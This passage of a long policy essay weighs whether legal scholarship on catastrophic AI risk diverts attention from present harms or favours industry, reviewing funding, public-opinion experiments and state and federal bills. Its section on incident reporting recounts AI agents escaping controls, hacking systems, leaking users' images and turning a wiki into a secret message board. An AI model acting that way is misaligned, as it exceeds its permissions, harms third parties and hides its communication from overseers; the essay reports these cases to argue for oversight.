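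Technology-law scholars have their own funders. In 2017 Calo helped run a lab that received money from Microsoft and the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations. Money would move from research on present harms to research on catastrophe if funders like these changed their priorities.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that attention to catastrophe has taken attention from present harms. They break the distraction argument into premises and dispute most of them, including the assumption that one cause can gain attention and resources only if another loses them. Someone drawn to AI by a headline about extinction may go on to read about biased hiring software. Much of their evidence comes from a 2023 post on effective altruism's main discussion forum, written by someone who works in AI governance and feels closer to the people who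 worry about extinction than to their critics. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a well-known open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. Uuk and the post's writer are both interested parties, but other people can check the figures.

According to the post, in 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to efforts of this kind, but did not say over how many years.

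These funders didn't stop supporting work on present harms, so the worst fears of 2023 were evidently wrong. But foundations plan grants many months ahead, so a change in priorities that spring might not have affected grants made in August. The two groups also aren't law schools, and growth on one side doesn't make the two sides equal. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a complaint about a "resource imbalance", in which people who worry about extinction are better organised, recruit more students and place more allies in influential jobs. It notes that some of those people deny any imbalance.

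Work on catastrophic risk is more likely to draw lawyers away from present harms than to draw money away from them. A donor can create a new post in a week, but whoever fills it has to give up other work. Some of the hundreds of newcomers who applied to the Legal Priorities Project's summer institute might otherwise have become privacy or discrimination lawyers. Others would have gone to commercial firms and done nothing about present harms either. The number of applicants doesn't show how many were in each group.

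The number of people involved is still small. LawAI had 28 staff at the end of 2025, and the United States alone has nearly 200 accredited law schools. Even if all 28 had instead become professors of technology law, they would have added only about one professor for every seven of those schools.

A professor who works on both present harms and catastrophic risks has less time for each. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Arbel, Tokson and Lin propose licences for AI, gives about five pages to discrimination, fraud and privacy as present harms, about eight to possible future harms such as mass unemployment, and about thirteen to the alignment problem. Whether this took attention from present harms depends on what the three would otherwise have written. They say legal scholars had already done excellent work on particular uses of AI but very little on regulating the technology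 as a whole, so they were trying to fill a gap in the literature.

The two groups of scholars also meet at conferences. Kolt thanks participants at the 2023 Privacy Law Scholars Conference and the Consumer Law Scholars Conference for comments on *Algorithmic Black Swans*. Conference places are limited, so this paper on catastrophe may have taken one from a paper on credit scoring, but privacy scholars also got the chance to argue with it.

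Kolt argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that society has put significant resources into well-documented harms, such as racial bias in the software that predicts reoffending, and far fewer into larger dangers to infrastructure and democratic institutions. Kolt supports this by showing what proposed regulations left out, but doesn't count grants or articles, so the claim is no better proved than the opposite complaint, that attention to catastrophe takes attention from present harms.

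An hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on preventing a catastrophe, and if the catastrophe is likely enough, the hour would be better spent on prevention. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel over resources to disagreement about that likelihood. People who think uncontrollable AI is a real prospect believe too little money goes to preventing it, while people who consider the risk negligible believe the money is wasted. Calo's argument shows that attention to catastrophe takes attention from other problems, but it can't show that it takes too much without a judgment about how likely catastrophe is.

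### Reforms that serve both aims, and reforms that don't

Even if work on catastrophe and work on present harms competed for lawyers, people harmed by AI now would lose little if the same laws helped them. Licensing is a good example. Calo mentions a proposal for an "FDA for algorithms", a regulator that would vet AI systems with serious potential for harm, as the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. Arbel, Tokson and Lin cite the same proposal among the best earlier work, along with an article by Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale on licensing high-risk AI. The licence that Arbel, Tokson and Lin propose covers non-discrimination as well as safety.

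Giving outsiders access to AI systems could also help with both present harms and catastrophic risks. Kolt proposes rewarding people who find flaws in these systems, but few would try for the rewards if they thought the company could sue them for looking. The scheme would work much better if the barriers Calo describes were removed. Researchers with legal protection could check the systems both for racial bias and for advice on making weapons.

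*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from present AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any source of news might handle a deadly pandemic badly. The paper describes possible mechanisms but doesn't estimate the size of their effects, so it shows that present harms and catastrophic risks could be linked but gives little indication of how strongly.

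In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a group of AI researchers argue that work on tangible, pressing problems can also reduce existential risk, without anyone making extinction a global priority. If they are right, a lawyer who worries about catastrophe could work on present harms first and lose little by it. The reply is that some dangers need measures that nobody would adopt to address present harms alone.

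Some reforms do serve only one aim. A law that applies only to the largest models will miss a small program that scores defendants or job applicants. According to Swoboda and colleagues, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, he said that smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous as the largest ones, and he also worried about the burden on the state's AI companies. Weil's punitive damages would apply only to accidents related to a much larger danger, so they would not help someone whom an algorithm had wrongly refused a loan.

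The same is true of some measures against present harms. Retraining displaced lorry drivers would not make an AI system easier to control. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that removing bias and abuse from a model's training data might do a great deal against discrimination and nothing against extinction. Calo is right about such cases, because a regulator with a small staff would have to choose between the two kinds of measure.

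### Experiments on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

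Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

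The extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument held for these readers, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the results for those ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

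| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
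| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results supports the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by almost half a point out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This result did not recur in the third study, which is the better guide because it was larger and had each participant rate every statement about immediate harms, rather than one picked at random. Participants in every group of the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

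This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers indifferent to bias or job loss. It is much weaker evidence against Calo, because participants didn't have to choose between the dangers. They could give both the highest rating, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both, and a congressional committee has limited time for hearings. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a handful of headlines, not what law professors study or what foundations fund.

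In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI catastrophe, goes too far in citing the experiments as showing that the distraction claim is simply untrue. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* more accurately takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are what matter for legal research.

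Some evidence suggests that people who want strong rules on AI have practical reasons to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that public concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They report that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public support. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations, so they have an interest in finding messages that work, but this also gives them a reason to get the answer right.

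Experts don't divide neatly into those worried about present harms and those worried about catastrophe either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists, who each picked the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the top choice got only about twice that. Several of the top choices, such as disinformation, are both present harms and possible routes to something much worse. But these choices don't show how the experts spend their time, and someone who picked both cyberattacks and disinformation may work on only one of them.

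### Bills and officials' time

Calo's "AI Policy Winter" has not arrived in the American states, which had at least 1,200 AI bills in 2025. Not all of those bills were about present harms, but most of the laws that Curl and Rozenshtein describe are. Nearly all states have banned sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, and more than half have restricted deceptive AI-generated material in election campaigns. Illinois has a law against discriminatory AI in hiring. Congress has required online platforms to take down intimate deepfakes when a victim notifies them.

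Laws against present harms have also had setbacks. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on biased decision-making systems, and Colorado postponed its own law on the subject until at least June 2026. Federal courts blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws could suppress parody and satire. Concern about extinction had no obvious part in these setbacks, and the courts would have applied the First Amendment regardless of what the Center for AI Safety had published.

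The states might have done even more about discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction, but their record shows that legislators can handle several AI problems at once. Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the same year he vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Swoboda and colleagues also cite, dealt with bias, fraud and job loss at the height of the publicity about extinction, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

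The clearest example in support of Calo's view is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects connected with existential danger, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The government said that existing international bodies and national laws could deal better with bias and job loss. This division is reasonable, provided that someone does deal with those problems. But ministers have little time for AI, and they spent most of this meeting on catastrophe.

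LawAI devotes at least some of its resources to present harms, which critics accuse people who worry about extinction of neglecting. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a LawAI working paper, Curl and Rozenshtein sort the harms from AI into six categories: security threats, misinformation, bias, loss of privacy, economic harm and psychological harm. They describe a lawsuit against Clearview AI, a company that built a facial recognition database from billions of images taken from the internet, and explain why the existence of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness makes bias hard to regulate. They leave out the environmental damage from building AI systems, which Calo counts among the present harms.

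One working paper can't show how LawAI's staff divide their time. Calo's objection would be much easier to judge if someone counted the articles that American law reviews published each year on algorithmic discrimination and on catastrophic risk, before and after the large grants began. It would also help to ask the people who took the new posts what they would otherwise have done. A fall in articles on discrimination would support Calo's objection, particularly if many of those people had planned to write about it.

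## Whether the existential framing leads to rules that suit the industry

Even if lawmakers can find time for both catastrophe and present harms, their rules against catastrophe might suit AI companies. Critics give several reasons to expect this. Executives who warn of extinction lose little and make their products look powerful. Licences, and thresholds based on computing power, could keep out smaller rivals. Laws that require companies to assess and reduce risks are usually written on the assumption that the technology will go ahead, and they give injured people few rights.

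These complaints are hard to reconcile because some concern heavy burdens, such as a licence that only a rich company can obtain, and others concern light ones, such as a duty to write a risk assessment. Lawmakers who avoid one complaint may provoke another, so it matters which rule a critic has in mind.

### What executives gain by warning of extinction

In his Undark essay, Calo asks why the people who build AI and profit from it are leading the call to worry about it. He thinks most signatories of the 2023 extinction statement are sincere, but he sees two advantages for them in focusing on extinction. One is that a hypothetical danger requires nothing like the staff and money needed to reduce present harms such as error and bias. Calo notes that the stock market had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off people who worked on privacy, security and ethics.

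The other advantage is publicity. A business owner who hears that AI could end the world may conclude mainly that it is very powerful and that competitors will soon use it. Governments may worry about China in the same way and hesitate to regulate. Calo finds it telling that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the extinction statement and also warned that the company would leave the European Union if the rules there became too burdensome.

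In *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, Hartzog (2024) calls the "techno-doomers" a "dramatic division of the AI hype machine" and says their fears don't seem to stop them from building AI as fast as they can.

Benefiting from the existential framing does not prove that executives promote it for that reason, and Calo presents his account as easy to imagine, without documents or testimony. The simplest alternative, given in a reader's comment below the essay, is that the executives believe what they say and think companies can only slow down together. Executives who warn of extinction also risk prompting legislators to act. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme, which he would be unlikely to do if he only wanted to be left alone. The request makes more sense as self-interest if a licence would hurt his rivals more than it would hurt OpenAI.

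Hartzog, like Calo, is not writing about legal scholars. LawAI has no AI model to sell, and its proposals would suit the industry only if executives would choose them. Executives clearly would not choose Weil's punitive damages, since in the example given earlier a company could owe an extra $10 billion after one minor accident. Hartzog and at least one LawAI research affiliate, Chinmayi Sharma, agree about the industry's incentives. Hartzog cites an essay by Sharma for the point that companies will probably sacrifice safety when protecting it would mean losing a competitive advantage.

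### Licences and smaller rivals

The best developed legal argument against licensing comes from Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), a group of eleven lawyers and computer scientists, most of them at Stanford. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* assesses four popular proposals, which would require developers to disclose information, register their models, undergo audits or obtain licenses. Guha and colleagues are answering politicians, executives and commentators, and they consider licensing particularly easy for an industry to capture.

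Their reasoning starts from other licensed fields. One study they cite put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market in America at $1.141 billion, which few newcomers can afford. That figure covers research and development, so it greatly overstates the cost of approval. Another study links lobbying by doctors to a higher chance that a state will license health care jobs. By one historical account, licences for doctors, beauticians and plumbers, combined with racist admissions by unions and professional schools, sharply reduced the number of Black Americans in those jobs. Other research found, however, that licensing improved the quality of some previously unregulated health care.

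Guha and colleagues fear that AI licensing would leave a few large companies holding the licences and everyone else without access to the most advanced systems. This could make AI less safe as well as less competitive, because outsiders often find flaws that developers miss. A licensing agency would also need technical staff whom governments struggle to hire, and it would have difficulty making developers abroad comply.

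Free-market writers make much the same complaint. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by AEI, a conservative-leaning Washington think tank, argues that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of government approval much more easily than start-ups can. It adds that economists were less surprised than most when Altman asked for licensing.

The licence proposed in Arbel, Tokson and Lin's article is more vulnerable to this objection than any other proposal by catastrophic-risk scholars. It does not exempt small companies, so a start-up with ten employees might need permission before it could begin. Some of that burden may be justified if the danger is great enough. But a legislator who shares these scholars' fears could still reasonably ask for an exemption for small companies, which would require a threshold for deciding who qualifies.

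### Where to set the threshold

Most of the recent American bills apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Legislators usually identify these models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, commonly with a threshold of 10^26. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, covered only models whose training also cost more than $100 million.

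The two figures may have described the same models at first, but *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) explains how falling prices would separate them. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in the year a law passes. If the price of computing then halves, the same training costs $50 million:

10^26 operations at the old price = $100 million

10^26 operations at half the price = $50 million

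A company could now perform almost 2 × 10^26 operations before the law applied to it. If prices fell to a tenth, it could perform almost 10^27. A model the legislators meant to cover would be exempt, although just as dangerous as before.

Dropping the dollar figure solves only part of the problem, because developers also find ways to get the same ability from less computing. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* quotes a 2024 industry letter warning that a fixed amount of computing might not reflect the risks of future models. Companies had an obvious interest in saying so, but Guha and colleagues make the same point about licensing.

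Guha and colleagues also discuss the nerve-agent experiment that Kolt cites. The experiment used a drug-discovery program, not a large language model, so a rule for the largest models would not have covered it. They suggest that controlling laboratories and the suppliers of raw materials may be a better way to prevent chemical or biological attacks.

A high threshold therefore protects start-ups but misses small dangerous systems. A low one catches more of those systems but means small companies need lawyers. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), tried to ease this trade-off by placing more duties on large developers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that the July 2026 version required basic safety information and incident reports from anyone who trained a model with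 more than 10^26 operations. A "large" developer would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. A company counted as large if it had $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, says the bill would let smaller innovators spend their time building technology instead of dealing with red tape. This is a good answer to the fear about start-ups, because a company that has spent a billion dollars can afford an auditor, but it doesn't address the fear about small models.

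LawAI (2026) has published a more unusual proposal, an "automatability trigger", under which a safety law would take effect only once AI could do most of the work of complying with it. In the sample clause, a program would first have to be able to identify which models the law covered, with error rates of at most 1% and at a cost of at most $10,000 per model. One author favours substantial regulation and the other prefers a hands-off approach for now, but both want to prevent the law from unintentionally protecting the largest firms from competition.

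The trigger would help small companies, but it would also delay the law until obeying it cost almost nothing, which large companies would like just as much. The authors concede that a government hostile to regulation could put off declaring the condition met. Of the LawAI ideas described here, this one comes closest to what the critics fear.

### Rules that assume the technology will go ahead

Risk regulation lets an activity go ahead but requires its risks to be assessed and reduced. Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, examines five examples in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023): the European Union's data protection law, the draft of its AI Act, a federal bill and a Washington State bill on automated decisions, and voluntary guidance from the American standards agency NIST. The article is concerned with matters such as hiring software and medical algorithms, not extinction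 or longtermism.

The main complaint is that risk regulators try to fix a technology so that people can use it, without first asking whether they should. Kaminski calls this approach "techno-correctionist", a word she borrows from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. For example, a court might spend years making its sentencing software less biased and never consider whether judges should use statistics to sentence people at all.

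Risk regulation also works best on harms that can be measured. An inspector can test a river for a toxic chemical, but there is no agreed way to measure an insult to someone's dignity, so harms of that kind tend to be left out of the calculation. Sometimes a number also reflects a policy choice. When American regulators used animal studies to judge how much of a chemical people could safely eat, they settled on a conversion factor of one hundred, which looked scientific but was largely a decision about how cautious to be. Kaminski, following the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, calls this a "science charade" and objects that it shields political choices from voters.

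Finally, an assessment pays nobody. If a company assesses its product properly and the product still hurts someone, the victim usually gets nothing under these rules and has to find some other ground for a lawsuit. Lawsuits also tell regulators what is going wrong. Without them, regulators who want to keep their rules up to date may depend on the companies for information, which makes capture more likely. The draft AI Act gave no rights at all to the people affected by AI systems, which Kaminski found odd in a law meant largely to protect human rights. (The final Act includes a right to complain and, for some decisions, a right to an explanation.)

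Part of this criticism supports the catastrophic-risk scholars. Kaminski allows that risk regulation is arguably well suited to taking precautions against catastrophe, although nobody can foresee every danger. Kaminski also faults the five examples for neglecting stronger tools, such as licences, kill switches, emergency drills and predefined points at which a system must be shut down. In the article's abstract, Kaminski asks lawmakers to consider conditional licensing, liability and mandatory design rules. Arbel, Tokson and Lin propose licences and sometimes outright prohibition, and Weil proposes liability. These proposals go well beyond the light rules that Kaminski criticises.

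The objection about false precision applies more strongly to Weil's scheme, under which an award of billions of dollars might depend on a court's estimate of how likely a disaster was. Two honest experts could differ on that estimate by a factor of a thousand, and a judge who picked one of their figures would in effect be deciding how much risk society should accept.

Hartzog wants more than Kaminski does. He expects companies to collect all the personal data they can, and the public to get used to it, whatever happens to the technology. He thinks transparency and consent can't stop this because companies can condition people to agree to almost anything. He also distrusts rules that leave the industry much room for interpretation. He proposes instead a legal duty of loyalty to the people whose data a company holds, rules about how products are designed, default settings that limit data collection,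 and bans on collecting some kinds of data. *Against AI Half Measures*, by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, makes the same argument more generally. It argues that transparency alone does not produce accountability and that lawmakers must start setting clear limits.

A legislature could adopt the whole catastrophic-risk programme, including licences for frontier models and damages for near-disasters, and leave intact the business model Hartzog objects to. A company could obey every rule in Kolt's or Weil's article and still record everything its customers did, though that isn't a defect in a proposal to prevent pandemics.

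### Reporting what went wrong

LawAI's most specific demand in 2026 came in August, when Mackenzie Arnold called for compulsory incident reporting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute had all just announced that AI agents had escaped their controls, and Arnold said voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient. According to LawAI, Arnold wanted the reporting backed by a power to investigate serious incidents. Arnold also wanted officials to see more of how companies use unreleased models internally, and the government to prepare its own response before the next major incident.

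LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* shows why a company's own account may not be enough. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted that its agents had also turned a German wiki into a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and broken into a private Australian government Medicare portal. Anthropic disclosed four cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to other people's systems, and Google said its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

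A power to investigate would be unwelcome to any company that wanted to choose what it disclosed and when. It would also help with some present harms, since leaked pictures are an ordinary breach of privacy. But the 53 users would get no money from a report to the government, so reporting would have to be combined with liability to meet Kaminski's complaint about compensation.

LawAI is also open about wanting to limit the burden of regulation. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality", under which governments would quickly build up expertise, information and legal powers but avoid overregulation in the short term. They favour measures that LawAI says would increase safety "without imposing significant costs on innovation". A critic could fairly say that this rules out, from the start, some of what Hartzog wants. Winter and Bullock's reason is that nobody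 yet knows what advanced AI will be able to do, which is also a reason for someone other than the companies to collect the facts.

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules with safety evaluations, outside audits and a test that models must pass before the government buys them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on methods that do not yet exist. A company can support audits in principle for years if nobody has worked out what an auditor should check. The blueprint is better evidence for the critics than anything in the extinction statement, because in it a company describes the rules it would accept.

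### Three state laws

Legislation in California and New York offers a more practical test. The table compares SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, with two later laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The RAISE Act figures are those agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
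| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, follow a written safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

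SB 1047 has the closest link to the funded scholars. The Center for AI Safety hosted the 2023 workshop that led to CLAIR, and its political arm was one of the bill's sponsors. The bill is a fairly good example of the rules that people worried about catastrophe want. Most of the industry opposed it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported it.

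This is strong evidence against the idea that the existential framing naturally produces rules the industry wants, and fairly good evidence for Calo's suspicion about executives. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction statement the year before. When a legislature considered a bill to address the danger they had described, only Anthropic came to view it favorably, and only after the sponsor had weakened it. OpenAI said that such rules should come from Congress, a respectable position, but Congress had no comparable bill close to passing.

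After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of the group's three leaders, and Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of its report. Both had also worked on Guha and colleagues' critique of licensing. SB 53 followed from that report. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the law requires the largest AI companies to disclose their safety plans, report the most serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It does not require a licence. It also sets up a public computing cluster, intended to let people outside the large companies do advanced work.

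The charge that the rules shut out rivals is therefore weak for SB 53. A start-up with revenue of $20 million a year escapes nearly all of the duties, however much computing it uses, and may one day be able to use the state's computers. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations still criticized the bill, while Anthropic endorsed it before it passed.

The charge that such laws are too lenient is much stronger. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53's largest fine for one violation is 0.2% of that. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $100 million to train could have owed $10 million for a first violation that did serious harm, and $30 million for the next. SB 53 also dropped the earlier bill's duty to take reasonable care, its shutdown requirement and its yearly audit. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more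 than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, so the definition does not cover a biased hiring program.

Of the kinds of risk regulation Kaminski distinguishes, SB 53 looks most like enterprise risk management, in which companies control their own risks and the state encourages them to do it well. The law also makes companies' plans for managing those risks public. Kaminski warns that these two aims can conflict, because a company may examine its failings less frankly if it has to publish the result. Hartzog and his co-authors would presumably call the law a half measure.

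New York's law went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul agreed to sign only if legislators brought it closer to California's law. Andreessen Horowitz opposed the act, and a political fund backed by the firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, its first target. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke well of the version Hochul signed.

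In both states, frontier AI rules became law only after losing the parts that companies disliked most. The earlier drafts suggest that worry about catastrophe led to stricter rules and that lobbying and cautious governors made them milder. Read without those drafts, SB 53 and the RAISE Act might well give the impression that such worry leads to rules that suit the industry. Bills on biased algorithms seem to face similar resistance, judging by the setbacks in Virginia and Colorado.

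### Bills in Congress at the end of 2026

Congress has now moved back towards stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under discussion on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for testing advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None is law. How the proposals treat stricter state laws is part of a separate dispute, in which critics and funded scholars often agree.

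The mildest proposal, a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards and is the most open to Hartzog's objection. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is effectively a licence. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. AEI's worry about start-ups applies directly to Schiff's bill, though the damage would depend on where he sets the threshold for "advanced".

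The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its sponsors, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Regulators could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

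The industry seems unlikely to have chosen these rules. The liability clause seems to fit the attack on Hugging Face exactly, and it would give a victim the claim for compensation that Kaminski finds missing from risk regulation. Placing evaluators inside companies does risk capture, since inspectors who share an office with the people they inspect may come to share their views. The other two bills rely on independent organisations for testing, whose independence may suffer if the companies pay them. Delay is a more immediate weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

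The funded scholars' influence is easier to trace on these bills than on the state laws, though still only in part. When Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte circulated the Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, LawAI published a commentary on how to improve it. Such commentary is public, so anyone can check whether it recommends requiring more of companies or less, which is a better test of the objection than who the institute's donors are.

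### The opposite charge

In September 2026, some chatbot subscribers alleged in a lawsuit that AI leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Antitrust law normally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, because customers then pay more or get a worse product. Arbel and colleagues raised almost the same problem in 2024, when they asked about agreed pauses.

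Calo and the subscribers both suspect that safety talk serves the companies, but they give incompatible accounts of what the companies do as a result. Calo thinks talk of extinction lets companies carry on much as before, while the subscribers claim it has helped companies to hold back.

The leaders have said similar things in public. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Rep. Whitesides's office says the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That request alone would be a weak basis for a lawsuit, because American antitrust law generally protects people who ask the government to act, even if they are competitors and would benefit. The subscribers will need evidence that the companies agreed among themselves.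 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, which suggests he thought such talks carried some legal risk. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption.

Some legislators want to reduce that risk. A bipartisan bill, the CATS Act, would remove antitrust barriers to sharing information about threats involving AI, and Senator Banks's office (2026) quotes a Google vice-president in support of it. Concern about dangerous AI could clearly produce a law that the industry wants here. Most people would probably accept an exemption that only let companies warn each other about attacks. An exemption that let them agree on when to release new models would be much harder to defend, since the public would have to trust that they were slowing down for safety and not for profit. If the government set the limits,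 as the SAFE AI Act would allow, the companies would not need to agree with one another.

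## Whether the premises are too speculative for law

The case for licensing AI developers, awarding punitive damages for near-disasters and limiting how fast models improve depends on a forecast that AI could do enormous harm. Some critics think the forecast is wrong. Calo made this objection in 2017, but later developments have made much of it out of date. Other critics think nobody can say how likely the harm is, and that lawmakers shouldn't restrict people based on a guess. This legal objection is harder to answer, because improvements in AI models don't settle how judges or legislators should act on a danger that nobody can measure.

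### Calo's technical doubts

When Calo wrote his 2017 essay, AI programs could beat anyone at chess or Go but could do little else. Drawing on several AI researchers, he argued that nothing in the field pointed towards a machine with the full intelligence of even a lower mammal. One computer scientist had told him that robots were about as smart as insects. He also saw no reason a superintelligent machine would try to rule the world unless somebody programmed it to.

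People who worry about AI reply that a machine needn't want power for its own sake to be dangerous. In Nick Bostrom's best-known example, a very powerful AI told to make paperclips destroys the Earth while mining for materials. Calo found this combination odd, because the machine would be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. He thought it about as unlikely as a machine that set out to conquer the world from malice.

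He took deliberate misuse more seriously, such as using AI to compromise nuclear security, destabilise financial markets or incite violence with targeted lies. But he thought the path from such crimes to human extinction was narrow, and "for now the stuff of graphic novels".

Calo also remarked that the warnings came almost entirely from people who had never worked in AI, such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. The Irish Times (2017) quoted an earlier, blunter version, in which he said they had no formal training in the field. In the published essay, Calo says that he has no such training either and acknowledges that some established computer scientists shared the fear. His argument lost any force it had when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in 2023.

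### What AI could do by the end of 2026

Calo's doubt about general ability has held up least well. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

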